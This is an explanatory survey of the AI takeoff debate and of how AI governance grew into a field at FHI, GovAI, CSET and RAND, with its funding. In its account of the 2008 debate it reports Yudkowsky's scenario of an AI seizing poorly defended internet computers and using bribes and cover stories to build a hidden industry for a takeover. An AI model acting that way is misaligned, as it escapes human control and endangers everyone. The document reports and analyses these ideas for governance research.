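# Political science and international relations in the AI takeoff debate, and the making of AI governance as an academic field

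## The takeoff debate and the political claims inside it

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Since the 2000s, researchers have debated how long this transition would take and whether whoever completed it first could dominate everyone else. Political scientists and scholars of international relations (IR), the study of how states deal with one another, joined the debate later, bringing theories of war, deterrence, power shifts and institutions. Some of them set up research groups that helped create AI governance. The term covers both the norms, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI and the academic field that studies them.

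### Terms and variables

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The required level of performance varies by paper. The definition in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas 2020) requires human-level performance in every cognitive domain, while the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) requires performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, and it is the usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff.

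A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Unlike AGI or superintelligence, it is a relation between political actors, so no test of an AI system could show on its own that somebody has one. People in the debate often overlook this. The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* (2024) defines takeoff as ending when the AI is superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization", which includes a political outcome in the definition of a technical process.

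Takeoffs can differ in speed, continuity, spread and visibility. Speed is how long the takeoff lasts, anywhere from hours to decades. Continuity is whether ability climbs through every intermediate level or jumps past some of them. A takeoff can be very fast without skipping any levels. Spread is the number of projects, firms or countries that hold AI near the frontier during the takeoff, and visibility is how much outsiders can tell about it. These properties don't determine timelines, meaning the date at which AGI arrives, so someone can consistently expect AGI next year and a takeoff lasting decades.

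### The exchange of 2008 to 2018

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could "foom", or improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts.

The core argument for a fast takeoff, in Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = m·t. If the investor uses it to buy more bonds, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, and returns grow exponentially, y = eᵐᵗ. On this picture, human brains have stayed roughly constant while the stock of knowledge they invest in has grown, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms reinvests in the brain as well. Yudkowsky expected this loop either to peter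 out or to explode, because humans could keep up with it only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

A slightly more general equation, dy/dt = m·yᵏ, makes the bet easier to inspect. If k is below 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the one before. If k equals 1, doublings arrive at a steady rate. If k is above 1, they come faster and faster, and on paper ability reaches infinity in finite time, though physical limits would stop it earlier. A small m spreads even steady doublings over decades, so the shape of the loop alone does not determine the pace in days or years. That pace has to be measured, which nobody could do in 2008.

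Yudkowsky also argued that humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA but differ enormously in what they have achieved, which weakly suggests a threshold in ability. He added that an AI that was improving only slowly might seize poorly defended computers on the internet, and the extra computing power could set off much faster improvement, much as piling up more uranium can start a chain reaction.

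Hanson doubted that one project could outrun the rest of the world, and in the comments under another post of the same day he and Yudkowsky came close to arguing about politics. Hanson pointed out that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it is for an AI to build what it needs for a takeover undetected. Yudkowsky replied that a socially skilled AI could supply excuses, bribes and cover stories. Hanson answered that this assumed a great deal, because a "week-old box" whose only visible act was to order some proteins by mail would have to build an industry more powerful than everyone else's combined. His objection is a good one, but neither of them brought evidence about how governments or firms watch one another or react when alarmed.

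Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into making it smarter divided by its resistance to improvement. In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The faster the takeoff, the more likely the leading project is to finish before a second one gets close. That project would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, and might use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

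Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for slow takeoff in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* later presented Christiano as the successor to Hanson's side of the debate. Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even a "slow" takeoff would change the world faster than any government has ever had to handle. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI, somebody will build a somewhat worse one and put it to profitable use, so many actors will already be richer and better armed by the time superintelligence arrives.

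### The pace of progress in late 2026

Researchers now have measurements that nobody had in 2018. The evaluation group METR tracks a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. This rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Horizons on test tasks may also not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from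 METR's measure with companies' own data and found the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, at an 80% success rate. Models' judgment also lags. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful.

The feedback loop itself has begun to show up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cited those figures as grounds for expecting that in 2027 AI systems will be good enough at research for a company to prefer them to its human staff. Davidson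 (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more cautious. In the loop, more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which yields more capable AI. The first link now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, but the second could still fail if experiments run short of computing power, and Davidson thinks an explosion "still could go either way".

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier put superintelligence most of a decade away. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces such AI before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other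 guest, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. They differ mainly over whether better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, can sustain it. Paul Christiano has come to expect trouble soon. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows down.

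MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how such a pace would affect technology in general. Total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used in notable training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms contribute roughly another factor of 3, and improvements made after the main training run contribute perhaps another factor of 3. Together, these amount to more than thirtyfold growth a year. Once AI contributes about as much to research as humans do, total effort starts growing at a rate closer to AI's. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that a century of technological progress would then take less than ten years. Research that depends on slow or costly experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

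### What the debate assumed about politics

The early participants were mostly philosophers, economists and computer scientists. They worked hard on growth curves but mostly relied on assumptions about politics, even though the subject kept coming up. The index in the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists posts from the 2008 series called "Total Tech Wars" and "Singletons Rule OK".

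The assumption that a lead in AI becomes dominance spread well beyond the original circle. Levin and Maas, writing from a politics department and a law faculty, suggest in a single sentence that AGI could mean "geopolitical dominance" for the first state to get it, then move on to the consequences. But a state with a better model must still turn it into better weapons or a richer economy, and even those may not make a rival surrender. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning the race guarantees no benefit without a "theory of victory", an account of how capability turns into competitive advantage and then into an outcome worth having. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the IR scholar James Fearon also doubts that superintelligence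 could disarm a nuclear power, because countermeasures could defeat attempts to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles.

Another assumption was that states would race, and for this one Levin and Maas did supply a mechanism. As long as governments believe that no amount of money would produce AGI within a few years, they give up little by cooperating. Once research has broken the problem into pieces that engineers can work on in parallel, that belief changes, perhaps abruptly, and every government has a reason to try to get there first. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to some $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. On this account racing depends on what governments believe, and there is more evidence of a push to race in the United States than in China. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on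 China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

The boldest assumption was that one actor could end rivalry altogether. That could happen only if its rivals failed to catch up, join forces against it or stop it in time. IR scholars have spent decades studying when states succeed at these things, and they usually start from three ideas.

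In IR, anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. It does not mean chaos, since states trade and sign treaties all the time. But if a state's partner cheats, no higher authority can step in, so the state has to worry about what the partner could do to it later.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe and prompt them to respond, which can leave everyone worse off even though nobody wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and other states cannot tell the two apart. AI that finds software flaws is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because a state can use it both to patch its own systems and to break into another's.

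"Balance of power" refers both to the distribution of strength among states and to a theory about it. In Kenneth Waltz's version, set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), states facing a dangerously strong rival tend to arm themselves or ally against it. If Waltz was right, a bid to end rivalry should provoke resistance. But resistance takes time to organise, so states could balance against a takeoff that lasts twenty years but not one that lasts three weeks.

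### Takeoff variables as political variables

Speed matters to an IR scholar because it sets the size and suddenness of a shift in power. Suppose two rivals improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, the leader is about three times as capable on whatever measure is doubling. If the doubling time halves, the same lead makes it about ten times as capable. Task horizons don't measure national power, so this example shows only how the arithmetic works. A state that sees such a gap coming may prefer to fight while it still can, which is the logic of preventive war.

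Faster change also leaves less time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that having to decide within a day would have led to a different and much riskier choice.

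Whether AI progress is continuous determines how much warning rivals get. If capabilities rise through intermediate stages, rivals face intermediate weapons and crises, and can adjust their forces or bargain along the way. A sudden jump would give them no chance to prepare in this way.

Low visibility creates what IR scholars call private information, meaning facts that one side knows about its own strength or intentions and the other does not. Two governments can both expect to win the same war when each knows only the facts about itself. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes this worse because it is harder to count than planes and missiles. Even close inspection gives the public limited information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company opened its research to the evaluators, then redacted most of the evidence they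 had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. More openness wouldn't always ease tensions, since Levin and Maas argue that a clear view of the path to AGI would set off the sprint.

Spread determines the number of rivals, and therefore how many parties an agreement must bind and how many could break it. The original debate usually counted projects and IR scholars usually count states, but neither count fits the present very well. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a contest between the United States and China in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach, and hold most of the knowledge about what the models can and cannot do. A government may therefore be an outsider to a takeoff on its own territory, facing private information held by its own companies as well as by foreign rivals.

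## How research groups on AI governance were founded and funded

The first lasting base for research on AI governance was in a philosophy faculty. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study how technology might affect humanity in the long run. James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur, paid for its first three years. According to Sandberg's (2024) insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016 came from the Oxford school that Martin had funded, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors.

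FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. In these years FHI mainly gave its researchers paid time. They did not have to teach and faced less and less pressure to publish in the usual journals, so they could work for years on subjects that few academic departments would have funded.

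Larger sums came after the book. In January 2015 Elon Musk put $10 million into a grants programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The programme recommended $1.5 million for Bostrom to set up the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge. According to the plan reproduced in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, the centre would develop policies for governments and companies before anyone built AI that exceeds human abilities, because safety strategies might take decades to put in place. Kumar gives 2015 as the centre's founding year, while Sandberg gives 2016, when the first papers appeared.

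Like the takeoff debate, those papers came from philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists, but some were already about politics. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, compared the development of AI with that of the atomic bomb, including the geopolitical competition around it. The centre also helped a political scientist at Yale set up his own group.

### Dafoe's groups at Yale and Oxford

Allan Dafoe was a Yale professor who studied peace between great powers. According to his profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he worked on the causes of the liberal peace (the rarity of war between liberal states), on reputation and honour as motives for war, and on statistical methods for telling causes from correlations. In 2016 he founded the Global Politics of AI Research Group with help from Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate working with the Strategic AI Research Centre.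 According to Kumar, they planned to cover subjects including geopolitical strategy, the domestic and international politics of AI development, policies that might keep the great powers at peace, and a record of who was investing in AI around the world. Most of these subjects had come up in the early takeoff debate, but no one in it had been employed to study them.

Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 and started the Governance of AI Program. In 2018 it became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which counts the Yale group as its earliest predecessor. Sandberg writes that the field had "a name, a plan, and a home" once Dafoe had published a research agenda.

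Oxford gave Dafoe a post as associate professor in the international politics of AI and access to doctoral students. By then FHI had funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation that funded the second grant was the largest the philosophy faculty had ever received.

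GovAI stayed small. In 2019 it had seven researchers and 16 affiliates, and its first fellowship took five people from more than 250 applications. A year later it had nine researchers and 21 affiliates, and the political scientists Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager had joined as senior visitors. Much of the work could have come from a politics department. GovAI's publication list for 2021 has seven items under "Political Science and International Relations", and some of them, such as a survey experiment on reputations for resolve in a crisis, were not about AI. Dafoe favored this breadth. He argued in 2020 that the field should acquire many kinds of expertise because nobody could yet be sure what the technical or geopolitical problem would look like.

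### Why GovAI left Oxford and FHI closed

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI never spent a large part of its biggest grant, and its staff, about 40 at the peak, gradually left. Sandberg blames the faculty's slow procedures. FHI's administrators joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also complains that FHI found it nearly impossible to make a senior appointment if the candidate's discipline belonged to another faculty, as political science and international relations do.

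GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 and became a non-profit. It raised $3.8 million, and the Centre for Effective Altruism became its fiscal sponsor and gave it operational support. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, and many of the early donors and researchers in AI governance came from it. In its report for that year, GovAI said the main benefit of the move was flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design. It also planned to do more policy work and help build up the field.

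In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

Sandberg is hardly a neutral witness, though he concedes that FHI neglected university politics. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives more of the university's side, though the magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy. The university found FHI difficult. Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and failed to cancel. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was badly received. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written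 in 1996, and concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom told Ough that the university had denied any link between the email and FHI's closure, and had said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

Much of this friction was specific to FHI and its faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group in the same faculty, outlasted FHI, and centres at Cambridge and Georgetown have remained part of their universities. But some of the friction would have arisen almost anywhere. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

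Policy work also has deadlines that universities are bad at meeting. In 2020 an FHI researcher, Jan Kulveit, wanted to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project to warn countries about a second wave. Philanthropists offered the money, but the university could not easily accept it, partly because Kulveit meant to hire outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. A group that hopes to advise governments during a fast takeoff would face the same problem with less time to solve it.

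AI companies also attracted governance researchers. Dafoe handed the running of GovAI to Ben Garfinkel in 2021 and became its president. *Allan Dafoe*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, describes him in that period as also leading the long-term strategy and governance team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Dafoe says in *Select Recorded Talks* that by July 2024 his job covered tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and the company's plans for reducing those risks. GovAI now lists him as Google DeepMind's Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance.

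A professor of international politics can model how companies might behave in a race, but someone in Dafoe's position can see what one of them is building and has a say in how it proceeds. A move like his is therefore a sensible way to get evidence. It also means that the founder of the field's best-known research group now works for one of the competitors that the field studies.

### Other centres

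Cambridge kept its groups inside the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and became its founding executive director. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British funder of academic research, gave Cambridge £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015) that the grant would run for ten years and create about ten postdoctoral posts, so that talented people could expect lasting careers in the subject. FHI, by comparison, hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them.

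Groups in and around Washington offered closer access to officials. CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and several of GovAI's affiliates went to work there, including Flynn and Remco Zwetsloot. Their early papers dealt with matters a congressional office could act on, such as how to keep AI researchers in the United States and where the semiconductor industry would find workers. The two organisations are still close, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, as a member of GovAI's board.

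CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had once worked at FHI and later became president of RAND, a large American think tank. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records that he divided the money among several projects, including a technology policy training programme and a new research centre on China. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025.

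RAND also now houses the group most explicitly devoted to IR's questions about takeoff. Its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative has become a permanent centre, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes a staff of technologists, strategists, economists and political scientists who study what AGI would mean for national security. They have run hundreds of "Day After" simulation games with policymakers and industry leaders. The centre is not a named recipient of any of the three gifts just described.

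Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with GovAI on a survey of 524 AI researchers, and Penn's global affairs institute, Perry World House, published a report on the researchers' views about immigration. The Institute for Law and AI grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, whose research agenda GovAI listed among its affiliates' work in 2021. The Oxford Martin School, which originally funded FHI, now has an AI Governance Initiative that employs Ord as a senior researcher and has Dafoe as a visiting fellow.

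The network was smaller outside Britain and the United States. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a GovAI affiliate in Switzerland, proposed a politically neutral hub for basic AI research, open to countries that might otherwise compete. The Western groups' work on China was mostly research about the country. Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote a report on China's AI strategy in 2018 and a newsletter that had more than 6,000 subscribers by 2019. A yearbook on AI governance in 2019, edited by Li Hui and Brian Tse, was more of a joint effort, with 50 contributors from 44 institutions. Tse later founded Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, and Tsinghua University opened an Institute for AI International Governance in 2020. Both organisations have links to Chinese officials that fellowships in London or Washington could not provide.

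### Fellowships and careers

GovAI now trains more people than it employs. In 2025, its research staff grew from 11 to 17 and its total full-time staff from about 30 to 40. It spent $11.9 million that year, nearly twice as much as in 2024. It also gave three-month fellowships to either 74 or 81 people (GovAI gives both figures in the same report). Fellows do a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people working in the field. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, and fewer than one in 200 applicants got a place.

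Another 15 people held year-long posts as research scholars, and GovAI lent some of its staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates economic policy. In April 2025 it moved its main office from Oxford to London, and in October it opened its first fellowship in Washington. Young researchers, who once needed a university supervisor to enter the field, can now start at an office near policymakers.

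About 60% of alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their GovAI fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Recent alumni have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Senate, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Institute for Law and AI. The fellowship's effect on these careers is hard to judge, because GovAI is so selective that many fellows would probably have found such jobs anyway, and it offers no comparison with the candidates it narrowly turned down.

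People trained in politics from the Oxford cohort have gone on to work in government, research and universities. Jade Leung wrote a doctoral thesis on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography shifted as those technologies matured. By late 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Garfinkel, who has a doctorate in IR, runs GovAI. Ding is an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, and Baobao Zhang, who worked on GovAI's surveys of public opinion, is also a political science professor. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

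GovAI's research changed as it moved closer to decision-makers. In 2025 it worked on companies' safety frameworks, ways AI might help terrorists and criminals, labour markets, regulation, American policy and AI agents. A company revising its safety policy or an official at the US Department of Labor can use such work immediately. Great-power politics had its own section in the 2021 publication list but no longer has its own workstream, although GovAI plans to study how states use AI, including for military purposes. The change is partly due to advances in AI, since in 2018 there were no powerful commercial models to regulate. As a result of the change, research on power shifts and war now depends more on RAND and university scholars.

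### The influence of donors

Critics say a few donors with similar beliefs decided what this field would study. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a separate non-profit. Some people Politico interviewed feared that the donors' concern with distant catastrophes would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, and might benefit the leading AI companies.

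By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives), and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave about four-fifths of that total. It was still supporting GovAI in 2025, alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

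RAND names 19 philanthropic supporters for the whole division that houses its AGI centre. They include Coefficient Giving, Tallinn, Longview, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Some others, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, have no special connection with AI. Donors and researchers also sat on the same boards. The five-member advisory board that GovAI set up in 2021 included Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

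RAND replies that its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. That may well be true, but the criticism is mostly about which questions researchers ask. A donor who worries about catastrophic risks from AI can influence those questions without dictating conclusions, by funding people who already share the worry and who will then hire and train others. Sandberg, writing as an admirer, describes Open Philanthropy as "aligned with FHI's mission", which is roughly what the critics have in mind.

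He also gives the best reply, which is that ordinary academic funding steered FHI too, and in his view steered it worse. The institute studied enhancement and insurance partly because the EU and Amlin would pay for them, and when money was short FHI complained in a comment of having to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. Unrestricted gifts let researchers choose their own subjects. Philanthropists still aren't neutral, but critics need to compare them with the other funders available at the time, few of whom wanted to pay for research on superintelligence and world politics in 2015.

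RAND as a whole is also much less dependent on these donors than GovAI. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grant-makers and donors, and governments sponsor most of its research. This is less reassuring about the AGI centre, because it runs on philanthropic gifts and RAND's own operating income. The Leverhulme grant to Cambridge and a €2 million European Research Council grant to FHI are better evidence that conventional academic funders supported related work.

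Some researchers funded by these donors criticized the ideas behind the funding. In 2020 Garfinkel argued that the classic case for catastrophic AI accidents often rested on vague abstractions and toy thought experiments, and he questioned whether economic history points to an explosion in growth. The next year he was running GovAI, which Open Philanthropy still funded. Eric Drexler, another FHI researcher, argued that most useful AI might never need to be an agent with its own goals. So the donors did not require researchers to agree with them. But both men were still working on questions the donors cared about, and critics would point out that scholars with quite different questions were never included.

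Reliance on a few rich people also carries a financial risk. Ough recounts that in the summer of 2022, staff from FHI and neighbouring organisations repeatedly flew to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to donate huge sums. His business collapsed amid fraud that autumn, and the planned funding was lost.

Outsiders cannot always find out who funds a research group. When a reader asked about one of the donors in GovAI's 2021 report, GovAI deleted the name because the donor wanted to stay anonymous. GovAI said the donor was a non-profit whose money came from outside the AI industry, but readers could not check this.

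## The 2018 research agenda and the questions it set

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) is a research agenda of about fifty pages that set out what the new field should study. Dafoe first drafted it in July 2017. It consists mostly of questions, with references for anyone who wants to work on them. He warned readers that it could feel like a "firehose" and would not tell them which problem to choose.

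The field's name was still changing while Dafoe wrote the agenda. At a conference in Boston in 2017, he called the subject "AI strategy". That October he gave Oxford's IR scholars a talk titled *The Global Politics of the AI Revolution* (2017), and when he returned a year later, his talk was titled *AI Governance* (2018). His Stanford talk in January 2018, *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), already had the agenda's three-part division, but it used "AI governance" only for the last part, on which global institutions to build. By August he was using the term for the whole field and had renamed that part "AI ideal governance". The term suits a political scientist better than "strategy", which suggests a single planner with a goal, because it leaves room for firms, voters and governments that want different things.

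### The scenario and the four risks

Dafoe asks readers to suppose that, a year from now, a leading AI lab sees profound progress coming. With a big push, it expects to reach superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These domains might include hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research. Nobody knows which capabilities will come first or how they might combine. He defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

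Dafoe's scenario has the short timetable of a fast takeoff but leaves out the claim that the leader will dominate everyone else. A political scientist can therefore work on it without first settling the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In late 2026, AI is advancing at a similar pace but with less secrecy, because several companies are near the frontier and outside evaluators publish measurements of their progress. Rivals therefore get more warning than they would in the scenario.

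Dafoe distinguishes AI governance from AI safety, the technical work of building AI that behaves as its makers intend. Governance concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI. For example, developing a method for detecting deception in a model would be safety work, while a rule requiring companies to use that method would be governance.

Dafoe treats safety and governance as categories that don't overlap and together cover everything needed for beneficial AI, but each depends heavily on the other. Preventing a catastrophe might add 1–10% to the cost of a system, 10–100%, or more than 100%. If safety is cheap, companies may pay for it under ordinary commercial and legal pressure. If it is expensive and a small lead brings large rewards, they will be tempted to skip it, and governments may need much more drastic institutions. People working on governance therefore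 need an estimate of the cost, which only safety research can supply. Safety also depends on governance, because competitors largely determine whether a system's makers have time to test it. In Boston, Dafoe described a conjecture that aligning a finished system with human intentions is fairly easy if its makers have that time and almost impossible if they don't.

The agenda lists four sources of catastrophic risk, which come from different literatures. Robust totalitarianism comes from the study of domestic politics, and the worry is that surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could let rulers do without the public's support. Great-power war comes from IR. A state might attack because it fears a coming shift in power, or a crisis might escalate faster than people can manage. The risk of superhuman AI that does not share human values comes from the takeoff debate. So does value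 erosion, in which competitors keep giving up things they care about to gain power or wealth, although economists would recognise the mechanism.

Dafoe describes all four as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. The usual remedy for an externality is an institution that makes the responsible party bear the cost. He calls the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. That seems too strong for misaligned AI. Institutions can give researchers time and money, but that won't be sufficient if nobody knows how to align a superhuman system.

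### Questions about the technology

Dafoe explains the three clusters of questions by comparing the field to building a city. Research on the technical landscape is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics is like studying what developers and residents want and how they might get in each other's way. Research on ideal governance is like drawing the master plan.

The technical cluster opens with the takeoff debate's question of whether many transformative capabilities will arrive quickly and together. Dafoe puts it first because much of the agenda depends on the answer. If the capabilities all arrive in one rapid burst, research on the order in which they appear is wasted.

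He splits the idea of sudden progress into mechanisms that people can study separately. One general skill, such as learning efficiently from a few examples, might let AI do many tasks. AI might speed up AI research. Or progress might depend on several inputs that are useless without one another. For example, if progress equals the scarcest of three inputs, f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), then it is 0 when X is 0 and the others are 1. Raising X alone to 1 makes progress jump to 1. Y and Z were an "overhang", meaning they were already available but had no effect without X. Computing power, undiscovered algorithms and unread text could all be overhangs.

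Dafoe described another mechanism in a 2018 interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. At the time, training a system took roughly one million to 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A lab that had just trained its first AGI could therefore use the same machines to run perhaps 10 million copies. These figures describe the systems of 2018, but the argument still holds in a weaker form whenever training takes far more computing power than running.

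Other questions in the cluster come from security studies. Will AI make attack cheaper than defence? Will it make things easy to destroy but hard to capture? How likely is AI that gives leaders wise advice to arrive before AI that can carry out a decisive first strike on computer networks? Hardly anyone in the original takeoff debate had asked in this way about the order in which capabilities would arrive. That order matters because one world could be much more dangerous than another with the same average rate of progress.

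### Questions about politics

The domestic questions draw on research into why governments fall and what keeps them accountable. One is whether autonomous weapons would remove a historical check on dictators, who have needed officers and soldiers willing to fire on crowds. Another is what might suddenly turn the public's attention to AI. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Eisenhower administration already knew about Soviet progress and tried to persuade Americans that the launch was not significant. Public alarm still reshaped American technology policy within months. Dafoe asks what an "AI Sputnik" would look like, since governments might again have to follow public opinion.

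The questions about political economy concern who gets rich from AI. AI services are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and a company with many users gets more data to improve its product, so a few firms might capture most of the world market. Dafoe asks whether governments would then protect national champions, as they have with aircraft makers, and whether a country like Canada could keep the returns on its investment in AI or would see its talent move to Silicon Valley. He expects these questions to matter most while AI offers no strategic military benefit, because security concerns would dominate once it did.

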